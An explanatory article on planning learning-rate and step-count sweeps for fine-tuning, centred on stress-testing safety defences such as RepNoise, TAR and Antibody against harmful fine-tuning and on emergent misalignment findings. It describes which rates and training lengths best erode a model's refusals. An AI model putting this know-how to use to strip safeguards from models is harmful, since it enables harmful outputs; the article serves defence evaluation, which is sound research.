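# Designing learning-rate and step-count sweeps for fine-tuning on a limited compute budget

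## What a sweep measures and what it costs

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. It can also undo earlier training. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may stop refusing after a few hundred more updates, so researchers build defences meant to outlast fine-tuning. They test a defence by fine-tuning the defended model and observing its behaviour. The behaviour they see depends partly on the size and number of the updates. A sweep is a planned set of training runs that vary these choices to find out whether a result depends on them.

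Suppose a team has a defence to test and enough compute for 48 runs. It could attack the defended model in 48 different ways, but it would have nothing to compare the results with. It could run one recipe 24 times on the defended model and 24 times on an undefended copy, which would give a very precise result for that recipe only. It could also test both models at four update sizes and three training lengths, with two runs of each combination, though an average of two runs is unreliable. The right split depends on what the team wants to claim and how much compute each run takes.

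*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overturned the published conclusions about two defences, RepNoise and TAR, by rerunning the experiments with changes to, for example, the random seed, training software, schedule or data.

### What happens in one run

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). In training, the software feeds the model a few examples at a time, called a batch, and computes a loss, which is high when the model predicted those examples badly. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. One such update is a step:

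$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{direction}$$

The learning rate scales each update to the weights. Most fine-tuning uses the update rule Adam or its close relative AdamW, which rescales the update direction so that its size is near one for each weight. The learning rate is then roughly the distance a weight moves in one step. It usually changes during training. A common schedule raises it from zero to a peak over a short warmup, then lowers it back towards zero along a cosine curve, so "a learning rate of 1e-4" normally means the peak.

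Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \gamma BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072.

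The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's new matrices. Comparing runs that differ only in seed therefore shows how much the result varies by chance. The conditions are the things the experiment compares, here the defended model and the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the 48-run problem but about twice the size. They took four open-weight models, built six defended versions of each, and fine-tuned these and the undefended originals on harmful examples at three learning rates (1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4). Each of the 84 runs took 3,375 steps with a batch size of eight. All 72 runs on defended models made the model more harmful. The team used all its compute to cover more combinations, with only one seed for each.

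The first checkpoint saved in each run has the same weights as the released model, because warmup starts at a learning rate of exactly zero, so the first update changes nothing. A very low learning rate leaves the model practically unchanged even after a whole run. At 1e-8, 500 steps can move a weight only about 0.000005, even if every step points the same way, and typical weights are roughly 0.01.

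When the learning rate is too high, training can fail because the computed direction is only good near the current weights. A small step in that direction lowers the loss, but a large one overshoots to a point where the loss may be higher than before, and the next step starts from there. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 runs across nine models and checked whether each run predicted held-out examples better than the same model without fine-tuning. Thirty-eight did not. All 38 were LoRA runs at 3e-3, the highest rate they tried, and 16 of them were on one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

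In a safety experiment, a defence can look good at both ends of the range of learning rates and step counts for reasons unrelated to the defence. A model that fine-tuning has barely changed still refuses harmful requests, and one that fine-tuning has badly damaged may produce gibberish, which isn't a useful answer to a harmful request either. Zloczower and colleagues therefore measured general ability alongside harmfulness and attacked an undefended model with the same recipe.

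Between the two ends, the learning rate still changes the result considerably. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) varied it from 1e-7 to 1e-3. As the rate increased, the harmfulness score rose from 53 to 80 after ordinary fine-tuning and from 35 to 68 with the paper's own defence. The defence lowered the score by 18 points at the lowest rate and by 12 at the highest, but someone who saw only the 35 would describe it very differently from someone who saw only the 68.

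### Three kinds of claim

Those numbers can show which model does better much more readily than they can show that the defended model is safe. Safety papers make at least three kinds of claim about fine-tuning, and each kind needs a different sweep.

The most modest claim is that an effect occurs at a stated setting. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a paper on how harmless-looking fine-tuning erodes refusals, runs its main comparison with 1,000 examples, a batch size of four, a learning rate of 1e-4 and 300 steps, a little over one pass through the data. For some analyses it extends training to 1,000 steps to see whether the damage lasts. A gentler recipe that does no damage would not refute a claim that this recipe damages the model.

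*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares its method with earlier defences, fine-tuning them all at a learning rate of 1e-5 with batches of ten for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, or 2,000 steps. Using the same settings for every method may be fair, but it doesn't show whether the defences would rank in the same order at 1e-4. The question arises because the runs use LoRA, and O'Neill and colleagues found the lowest loss for LoRA near 1e-3, a hundred times the rate used here, though on quite different tasks.

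The most ambitious claim is that no setting within a stated range produces the harm. *Antibody* (2026) partly supports such a claim. It compares its defence with an earlier one, Booster, as the number of passes over the data grows from 10 to 100, and then over a range of learning rates. Antibody's harmfulness score stays below 10% at every training length, whereas Booster's climbs, but Antibody's score starts to rise significantly at a learning rate of 1e-4. The comparison with Booster looks strong, but the claim about a range holds only for learning rates below about 1e-4, and an attacker who holds the weights can choose a higher one.

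### The price of a run

The arithmetic of training is simple enough to do before renting anything. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the estimate that nearly everyone uses:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of weights (excluding the embedding tables, which matter little in a large model) and $T$ is the number of tokens the model processes. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Computing the update takes about four more, which brings the total to six. It takes twice as many as the prediction because the software has to compute how the loss depends on each layer's weights and also on each layer's inputs, which it needs to pass the signal back to earlier layers.

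LoRA skips most of that last computation, since the original weights never move. Thinking Machines count the operations for a square matrix of width $d$ with an addition of rank $r$, and the cost relative to full fine-tuning comes out at

$$\frac{2d^2 + 6dr}{3d^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{d}.$$

At a width of 4,096 and rank 16 that is 67%, and at rank 64 it is 70%.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with 16 examples per batch and 512 tokens per example, processes 500 × 16 × 512, or about 4.1 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2e17 operations. An accelerator (a graphics card or similar chip) that sustains 4e14 operations a second finishes in about 490 seconds, a little over eight minutes. LoRA would in theory take five and a half minutes. All 48 runs take about six and a half hours with full fine-tuning.

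The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That share is small for short examples and grows with their length. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) did a fuller count for Llama 2 7B and got 1.12 times the estimate, a difference small enough to ignore when planning a sweep. Miscounting the tokens can cause a larger error. $T$ includes the prompts, even when the loss covers only the answers. It also includes every epoch, or full pass over the dataset, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies the length of the dataset by the number of epochs. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, an example has about 5,500 tokens of input and 167 of answer, so a budget based on the answers alone would be too small by a factor of more than thirty.

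Hardware speed is the least certain number in the calculation. O'Neill and colleagues reached only single-digit to low-teens percentages of their chips' peak speed, partly because they split even a 0.6-billion-parameter model across eight chips. At 1e14 operations a second, the eight-minute run takes 33 minutes. They also found that LoRA and full fine-tuning took almost the same time per step, so LoRA's one-third saving in arithmetic saved almost no time. But their time per step varied by only about 0.3% across repeated seeds, so timing a few dozen steps on the actual machine will give a team a better estimate than the formula.

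A run also spends time on work other than training. O'Neill and colleagues report that the time from launch to finish overstated true training time by about 30%, because it included software startup and a final evaluation. A safety evaluation usually adds more time than that. The model has to answer hundreds of harmful requests, another model has to grade the answers, and the fine-tuned model has to be tested to see whether it is still useful. Generating 1,000 answers of 512 tokens takes about a twenty-fourth as many operations as the training run above, but it takes far longer than that fraction suggests, because a model writes one token at a time and has to read through its weights again for each.

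Measured times support this. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports that evaluating models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, took between 6 and 54 minutes per model and seed. Tests of general knowledge and school mathematics took another one to three hours, while training the comparison methods took less than an hour. An eight-minute evaluation after each of the 48 runs would raise the sweep's total from six and a half hours to 13. A 40-minute evaluation would raise it to 39 hours, and adding two hours of knowledge and mathematics tests per run would bring it to about 135 hours, of which training is 5%.

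Long training runs, by contrast, use far more compute than evaluation. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for models that score other models' answers, takes about eight minutes on an 8-billion-parameter model, while its developers spent 64 GPU-hours per epoch training each model of that size. Fine-tuning sweeps in safety mostly use short training runs, and evaluating checkpoints saved along the way further increases evaluation's share of the compute. Zloczower and colleagues processed about 2.6 million training examples, counting repeats and some extra undefended models, and generated about 2 million answers to harmful prompts from 2,016 checkpoints.

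Some of the budget goes to work other than the planned runs, so a team with 100 GPU-hours should probably plan fewer than 100 hours of runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for spotting unsafe prompts, reports a total of 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer cards, which cost $88.60. The main training runs took 45 of those hours. Pilots, data generation, follow-up experiments, setup and downloads took the rest.

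### Deciding which choices to vary

Fine-tuning involves many choices, called hyperparameters, including the learning rate, number of steps, batch size, schedule, LoRA rank and dataset. No budget is large enough to sweep them all. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are of no interest in themselves, but the experimenter has to tune them separately for each condition to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, and each adds a caveat to the conclusion. The playbook reflects the opinions of five practitioners, and Google explicitly does not present it as objective truth. It is about maximizing model performance, so parts of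 it fit safety work only loosely, but these categories carry over well.

The playbook gives the example of testing whether a network with more layers has a lower error. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best rate generally changes with the architecture and a comparison at one shared rate could favour whichever network that rate suits. The problem is even clearer in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so an experiment that compares the two at a single rate mostly measures which of them the experimenter tuned for.

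A hyperparameter's role depends on the goal of the experiment. The learning rate is fixed in an experiment that shows an effect at a stated setting. It is a nuisance hyperparameter in a comparison of a defended model with an undefended one, since the two may not be most vulnerable at the same rate. According to Google, the learning rate is rarely a scientific hyperparameter, because the best rate may change when the training setup changes. It is scientific, however, when a team claims that no rate within a range produces the harm, because the rates are then part of the claim.

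With unlimited compute, the playbook would tune every hyperparameter other than the scientific ones as a nuisance hyperparameter, so that no conclusion carried a caveat about a fixed value. On a limited budget, the more choices a team tries to tune, the worse it tunes each of them for each condition, and a condition can lose just because it was badly tuned. The playbook therefore advises fixing a choice when the resulting caveat does less harm than varying the choice would, and being most reluctant to fix choices that interact strongly with the scientific hyperparameters. By default, it treats the learning rate as a choice to tune.

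Quadrupling the number of steps quadruples the compute a run uses, while changing the learning rate doesn't affect it. The team's 48 runs of 500 steps therefore use as much compute as 12 runs of 2,000 steps. Adding conditions, widening the search range, spacing settings more closely within it and repeating runs with new seeds all use compute from the same budget.

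## Choosing the range and spacing of learning rates

The learning rate multiplies every update, so it is more useful to compare rates by their ratio than by their difference. Going from 1e-5 to 2e-5 doubles how far a weight can move in each step, while adding the same amount to 1e-3 increases that distance by only 1%. For five rates between 1e-5 and 1e-3, equal differences give 1e-5, 2.6e-4, 5.1e-4, 7.5e-4 and 1e-3. This leaves a 26-fold gap between the lowest two rates and puts the top four within a factor of four of each other. Equal ratios give 1e-5, 3.2e-5, 1e-4, 3.2e-4 and 1e-3.

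Measured results also tend to change fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 rates, each about 1.8 times the one before, for fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. With LoRA and a batch size of 64, accuracy was 6.9% at the lowest rate, 1.1e-5. Each of the next six rates added between 1.7 and 2.4 points, reaching 19.7% at 3.6e-4. Accuracy peaked at 20.5% at 6.3e-4, then dropped quickly to 13.3% at 2e-3 and 1.5% at 3.6e-3. On a linear scale, the climb to 19.7% would fit into the first 6% of the range.

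### How closely to space them

A grid with $k$ rates per decade over $D$ decades has $kD + 1$ points, because it includes both endpoints. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of $10^{1/k}$.

| Rates per decade | Ratio between neighbours | Points over two decades | Points over three decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 9 | 13 |

Each learning rate in the grid requires one run for every condition, training length and seed, so the grid shouldn't be finer than necessary. The spacing needed depends on the width of the basin. The basin is the range of rates whose results lie within a stated tolerance of the best one. With $k$ rates per decade, neighbouring rates are $1/k$ decades apart, so at least one falls in any basin that is at least that wide and lies inside the grid's range. Two rates per decade are therefore certain to hit any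 such basin half a decade wide or wider. If the basin is only a quarter of a decade wide and the team has no idea where it is, two rates per decade have about an even chance of hitting it.

The width of a basin depends on the tolerance, meaning how far below the best accuracy a learning rate can fall and still count as inside it. In the Gemma results, the rates within one point of LoRA's best accuracy run from 3.6e-4 to 1.1e-3, or half a decade. The rates within three points run from 2e-4 to 1.1e-3, or three quarters of a decade. The tolerance should be smaller than the difference the team hopes to claim. For example, a three-point tolerance is too wide for showing that one method beats another by two points, because a rate at the edge of the basin could lower either method's accuracy by more than that difference.

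The same experiment shows what a coarse grid can do to a comparison. Lee and colleagues also trained PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the added matrices from the largest components of the original weights. Taking every fourth rate from their results gives a sweep with one rate per decade, and there are four places where it could start. Taking every second rate gives two per decade, with two possible starts. This is the best accuracy that each of those sweeps would have produced at a batch size of 64:

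| Sweep | LoRA, best (%) | PiSSA, best (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per decade, from 1.1e-5 | 19.83 | 19.52 | −0.31 |
| One per decade, from 2e-5 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| One per decade, from 3.6e-5 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| One per decade, from 6.3e-5 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| Two per decade, from 1.1e-5 | 19.83 | 20.59 | +0.76 |
| Two per decade, from 2e-5 | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |
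| All 12 rates | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

Every row gives both methods the same rates and number of runs. But with one rate per decade, PiSSA's lead ranges from −1.35 to +3.14 points, depending only on where the grid starts. With two rates per decade, the lead is 0.22 or 0.76 points. Neither lead is large compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points at each method's best rate.

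A team that tried only one rate could do even worse. PiSSA leads by 3.14 points at 2e-4 but trails by 4.30 at 1.1e-3, so the team could honestly report either result, depending on which rate it chose.

Two learning rates per decade look like a reasonable default on this evidence. Doubling the number of rates again would have raised LoRA's best score by 0.63 points in one of the two cases and not at all in the other. But the evidence comes from one small model on one task, and a sharper peak would need a finer grid.

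### How often published comparisons skip this

Lee and colleagues ran their experiment because they suspected that much of the LoRA literature relied on comparisons at a single learning rate. They collected 64 papers that proposed an improvement on LoRA and compared it with plain LoRA. Of these, 54 were published at major conferences or in journals over the previous three years, and ten were preprints. Some papers tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from earlier work, so Lee and colleagues counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values on plain LoRA. By that standard, 46 of the 64 papers did not tune it. Only one paper varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

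The standard is a little strict, because it excludes a paper that tried two rates and ignores tuning on other types of model. But two rates are often too few to show a peak, and many of these papers reported large gains. PiSSA, for example, reported an improvement of around 10% on a set of school mathematics problems.

The team then retested nine of the variants against plain LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using four learning rates per decade and up to 16 in all. On Qwen3-0.6B, trained on mathematics, the best accuracies of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of each other, and the top two were 0.02 points apart. On three larger models, tested with fewer methods, the gap between the best and worst methods ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points. However, the methods peaked at different learning rates. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA peaked at a rate ten times lower than LoRA's, and two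 other variants peaked at rates about 18 times lower than LoRA's.

This shows that a three-point lead at one shared learning rate is weak evidence that a method is better, and safety papers often compare defences in the same way. It doesn't show that every published gain over LoRA came from poor tuning. The team left the schedule and warmup fixed, and they point out that LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, gained about 2% in a thorough sweep by its own developers.

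### Published starting values

The largest recent source of learning rates on which to centre a sweep is a study by O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that trains models for business customers. They fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four customer datasets. Every run made one pass over 5,000 examples. For LoRA, they tried five rates from 3e-5 to 3e-3 at four batch sizes. For full fine-tuning, they tried four rates from 3e-6 to 1e-4 at two batch sizes. That makes 28 combinations for each of the 36 pairs of model and dataset, or 1,008 planned runs.

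The best learning rate was close to 1e-3 for LoRA at every model size and close to 3e-5 for full fine-tuning. The team defined the basin as all rates whose validation loss, the loss on examples held out of training, was within 0.01 nats of the lowest. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss, and a loss 0.01 nats lower means the model gives the correct token a probability about 1% higher on average. Using 1e-3 for every LoRA run raised validation loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate for each case.

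They didn't simply average the best rates, which is worth copying. When a basin is flat, two neighbouring rates give nearly the same loss, and chance can decide which comes out ahead. So they fitted a formula for the best rate and judged it by how much loss its predictions would cost. The formula is

$$\text{rate} = C \times M \times \left(\frac{2000}{h}\right)^{p}$$

where $h$ is the width of the model, $C$ is a constant and $M$ is a multiplier that equals one for full fine-tuning. For LoRA, the data couldn't distinguish the exponent $p$ from zero, so width dropped out. For full fine-tuning of the Qwen models it was about 0.27, which would lower the best rate by only 17% for each doubling of width. A formula fitted to one model family also predicted good rates for the other, at an extra cost of no more than 0.004 nats.

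The values also worked well on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was not used in the fit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The LoRA rate of 1e-3 was the best one tried in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size, and the full fine-tuning rate of 3e-5 was best in six of eight. The team first ran full fine-tuning at 1e-4 on a larger mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. The loss from full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's only after they lowered the rate to 4e-5.

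The upper limit on the learning rate for LoRA was close to the best rate. Of the 144 LoRA runs at 3e-3, 38 failed and another 24 ended with a loss well above the lowest they had reached, so about 43% went wrong. The recommended rate was half a decade lower. None of the 288 full fine-tuning runs failed, which suggests that their grid stopped below the rate at which that method breaks down.

Thinking Machines reported a tenfold ratio between the two methods' best learning rates, and its fit to sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models gave 9.8. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, but they tested rates half a decade apart, so their ratio could only come out near 10, 33 or 100. The two studies therefore differ by only one grid step, and O'Neill and colleagues say that their data don't determine the ratio precisely.

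Part of the difference may also be real. LoRA starts with its matrix $B$ at zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown. A short run spends a larger share of its steps in this slow phase, so it can use a higher rate. Thinking Machines give a ratio of about 15 for runs of up to about 100 steps, though they call the evidence preliminary. O'Neill and colleagues' runs lasted between 78 and 625 steps. They also lowered the rate during training, whereas Thinking Machines kept it constant.

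A published LoRA learning rate means little without its scaling constant. Common software multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and the user chooses $\alpha$. Thinking Machines show that the size of the first updates is proportional to $\alpha$ times the learning rate, so 1e-3 with $\alpha$ = 32 starts off like 2.5e-4 with $\alpha$ = 128. Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues both used $\alpha$ = 32. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which was 128 in the Gemma experiment.

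That experiment shows that a borrowed learning rate can perform badly. At a batch size of 16, LoRA's accuracy peaked at 20.0% with a rate of 2e-4 but was only 11.7% at 1.1e-3, which is close to O'Neill and colleagues' default. The best rate rose to 6.3e-4 at a batch size of 64 and to 1.1e-3 at 128, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found that it barely changed with batch size. The two studies differ in models, data, scaling and measure of success, so it's hard to say why their results disagree.

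Outsiders can't repeat O'Neill and colleagues' sweep on the same data, because the datasets are private and belong to Baseten's customers. The team also chose the best rates by validation loss and didn't measure refusals or harmfulness. Among runs that shared a model, dataset and training method, lower loss went with better graded answers, but the grading covered only the customer's task. Their 1e-3 is a good starting point for finding a LoRA run that learns its task, but the study may be a poor guide to how that rate affects the model's safety training.

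### When the best point is at the end

If the best result in a sweep is at the lowest or highest learning rate, the team should add rates beyond that end, at the same spacing, until the results clearly get worse (the edge rule). Without these extra runs, the team can't tell whether a better rate lies outside the grid.

Suppose a team compared LoRA and PiSSA on Gemma at a batch size of 64 and stopped the learning-rate sweep at 2e-4. Both methods would do best at that last rate, with PiSSA 3.14 points ahead. Two more half-decade steps would extend the sweep to 6.3e-4 and 2e-3. LoRA would gain 2.92 points at 6.3e-4 and lose them again at 2e-3, while PiSSA would get worse at both rates. With each method at its best rate, the longer sweep would therefore reduce PiSSA's lead to 0.22 points.

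Extending the grid takes little extra compute because the earlier runs still count. Here it took two more runs per method. If the last two rates give nearly the same result, the one that looks best may do so only because of seed noise, so it's safer to extend the grid in that case too.

Published sweeps don't always report enough for a reader to check whether the best learning rate was inside the range tested. Lee and colleagues found that many of the papers in their audit that did tune reported only the best result. Thinking Machines plotted loss against learning rate for each LoRA rank to confirm that their sweep covered the best rate. O'Neill and colleagues marked every case in which the best rate was at the end of the grid, and checked that the shift they measured in the best rate between datasets remained without those cases. A plot of the results at every rate, for every condition,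 takes up little space and lets readers check the range themselves.

In a safety sweep, the team should apply the rule to the quantity its claim is about. If the claim is that a defence keeps harmfulness low, the "best" point is the one that's best for an attacker, where the model gives the most useful answers to harmful requests. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, harmfulness was highest at the last rate in the sweep, 1e-3, so a higher rate could produce even more harmfulness. A team with that result should keep raising the rate until the model can no longer do ordinary tasks.

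The team can stop adding lower learning rates once fine-tuning no longer changes the model's behaviour. The rule also matters less when the team limits its claim to a stated range. If it claims only that its defence works for learning rates up to 1e-4, it doesn't have to test 1e-3, although a reader may well ask why it stopped there.

### When conditions need different ranges

Two conditions can share a range of learning rates if their best rates are close together. If their best rates are far apart, a shared range that is too narrow will favour one of them. The clearest example of conditions with different best rates is full fine-tuning and LoRA. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, part of the documentation for its training service, warns that people often keep their old rate by mistake when they switch their code from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

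A simple model shows why the best rate can shift so much. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight $x$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the weight as follows:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta \lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

At $\eta = 1/\lambda$, a single step reaches the minimum at zero. Between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots but ends closer to the minimum than it began. Above $2/\lambda$, each step ends further away and training diverges. If the curvature is ten times as high, the learning rate above which training diverges is one tenth as large.

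Lee and colleagues measured the largest curvature at the start of training for several LoRA variants on Qwen3-0.6B. PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's, which matches its tenfold lower best learning rate. The match was looser for two other variants, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only about 18 times lower. The one-weight model leaves out a lot, including Adam's rescaling, so curvature is more useful for predicting that a range will shift than for calculating the new range.

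A defence that changes the model's weights could also change this curvature, and then the defended and undefended models might have different best learning rates for an attack. A team can't know this in advance, so it should check the edge rule separately for each model, even if both start with the same grid.

Other choices shift the range by smaller amounts. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and found that Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's. Muon's loss also rose quickly above its best rate, while AdamW's stayed fairly flat. From their shortest training examples to their longest, the best rate also roughly doubled for full fine-tuning and rose by about a third for LoRA.

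The evidence is mixed on whether the best learning rate for LoRA depends on the rank. Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. They credit the division by $r$ in the scaling constant, which makes the first updates the same size at every rank. But *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the best rate as shifting whenever the rank changes, and offers a mathematical framework for predicting the shift. Different scaling conventions may explain the disagreement. If a sweep compares ranks, it's safer to keep the division by $r$ and still check that no rank's best learning rate falls at either end of its grid.

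When the ranges differ by a known amount, a team can shift the grid and keep the spacing. O'Neill and colleagues did this, using five rates for LoRA and four lower ones for full fine-tuning. A single grid covering both ranges, from 3e-6 to 3e-3, would have needed seven rates for each method, for a total of 14 instead of nine. When the difference is unknown, the wider shared grid is probably worth the extra runs. It also avoids disputes about whether one condition got a more favourable range.

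### Safety can change inside the task basin

The best rates above were all chosen on task results, but safety can differ a lot between two rates that do almost equally well on the task. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced this in GPT-4o and found that cutting the learning rate to 0.03 times its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the model's performance on the coding task.

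Cutting the learning rate to 0.03 times its original value lowers it by about one and a half orders of magnitude. Task performance at the two rates differs by no more than 3%, so a team that tuned only for the task would have little reason to prefer one to the other. The experiment tested only one lower rate on one closed model, so it doesn't show where between the two rates the misalignment set in.

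Choosing the learning rate that gives the best task accuracy can also lead a team to choose the more damaging rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven harmless tasks at 2e-5 and 2e-4. The higher rate generally gave better accuracy, but on most tasks it also made the models considerably more likely to answer harmful requests. Earlier work had concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident through this kind of training. *DataRx* suggests that this work may have underestimated the risk because it used conservative learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

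Their results also suggest that the learning rate at which safety starts to fall may differ between models with similar task basins. Mistral-7B was the least safe of the three before any fine-tuning, failing on 65.5% of the requests in one test set, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It became substantially less safe even at 2e-5. Testing two learning rates a factor of ten apart can reveal a change but not where between them it happens.

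In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong examples of runs that fitted the training data just as well but left the model better aligned. In this experiment, a gentler schedule did not clearly improve alignment without worsening the fit.

The two findings on emergent misalignment may be compatible. Training loss can keep falling after a model has become good at a task, because the model assigns more probability to answers it already gets right. GPT-4o at the lower rate could therefore have kept nearly all of its task performance and still had a higher training loss. If so, a basin defined by loss would track changes in alignment more closely than one defined by accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

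Some task scores barely change across a wide range of learning rates. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA on general instructions, the model's score on an instruction-following test stayed between 26.6% and 28.2% from 2e-6 to 6.3e-4, a 300-fold range, but fell to 15.3% at 2e-3. Someone looking only at that score might think that all the rates below the drop had much the same effect on the model.

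A safety sweep should therefore run from rates that barely change the model to rates that break it. For an attack, the important part is the window of rates at which the model becomes harmful but still gives useful answers. The spacing rule for task basins also applies to this window, so two rates per decade are certain to hit it if it is at least half a decade wide. That spacing locates the rate at which safety starts to fail only to within a factor of about three, so a claim that depends on that rate needs more points around it.

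For LoRA with $\alpha$ = 32, a sensible first grid is 1e-5, 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4, 1e-3 and 3e-3. It starts at a hundredth of the usual best rate for the task and ends where many of O'Neill and colleagues' runs failed. For full fine-tuning, the matching grid would run from 1e-6 to 3e-4, because their runs were still stable at 1e-4. Testing a defended and an undefended model at six rates takes 12 runs for each combination of training length and seed. If all runs used the same amount of compute, the team with 48 runs could test four combinations, for example two training lengths with two seeds each.

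## Choosing step counts and pairing them with learning rates

Step counts, like learning rates, are easier to compare by ratio than by difference. Going from 64 steps to 128 doubles the training a model gets, while going from 960 to 1,024 adds less than 7%. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give the usual formula for how loss falls in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from scratch:

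$$L(T) \approx L_0 + A \times T^{-\alpha}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $L_0$ is the loss that more steps can't get below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of $T$ shrinks the gap between the loss and $L_0$ by the same fraction. Fine-tuning won't follow the formula exactly, but doubling is a sensible way to space the step counts.

Doubling also keeps the total number of steps down. Separate runs of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps total 1,984 steps, and the four shorter runs together use fewer steps than the longest one. Five equally spaced lengths over the same range would total 2,720 steps, with no run between 64 and 304. Multiplying by 1.4 each time would take nine runs and about 3,340 steps. Multiplying by four would take only three runs, but it would save just 640 steps compared with doubling.

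Short runs still need a full evaluation. At the speed assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, the five doubled runs take about 32 minutes to train, and their five eight-minute evaluations take 40 minutes.

The number of passes over the data depends on the batch size and the dataset:

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{batch size}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

With 5,000 examples and a batch size of 16, 64 steps cover about a fifth of the data and 1,024 steps go through it 3.3 times. A team should therefore report both the step count and the number of passes through the data.

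### The sum of learning rates

Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps often gives a similar result. To see which settings might behave alike, a team can add up the learning rates of all the steps in a run:

$$S = \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T$$

With a constant rate $\eta$, the sum is $\eta T$. If the rate falls from $\eta$ to zero along a straight line, its average is half the peak and the sum is $\eta T/2$. Cosine decay to zero gives the same total, because the curve spends as much time above half the peak as below it. Warmup changes these figures slightly. These three settings have equal sums:

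| Schedule | Peak rate | Steps | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4e-4 | 64 | 0.0256 |
| Constant | 1e-4 | 256 | 0.0256 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1e-4 | 512 | 0.0256 |

The one-weight model from the previous section shows why such runs may behave alike. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The weight has 36.6% of its starting distance left after 100 steps with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, and 36.8% after 1,000 steps with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. At low learning rates, gradient descent closely follows a smooth path called gradient flow, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps measures how far along that path the run has gone. Luo and colleagues found that pretraining runs with equal sums ended at similar losses, but the gap between them was too large to ignore.

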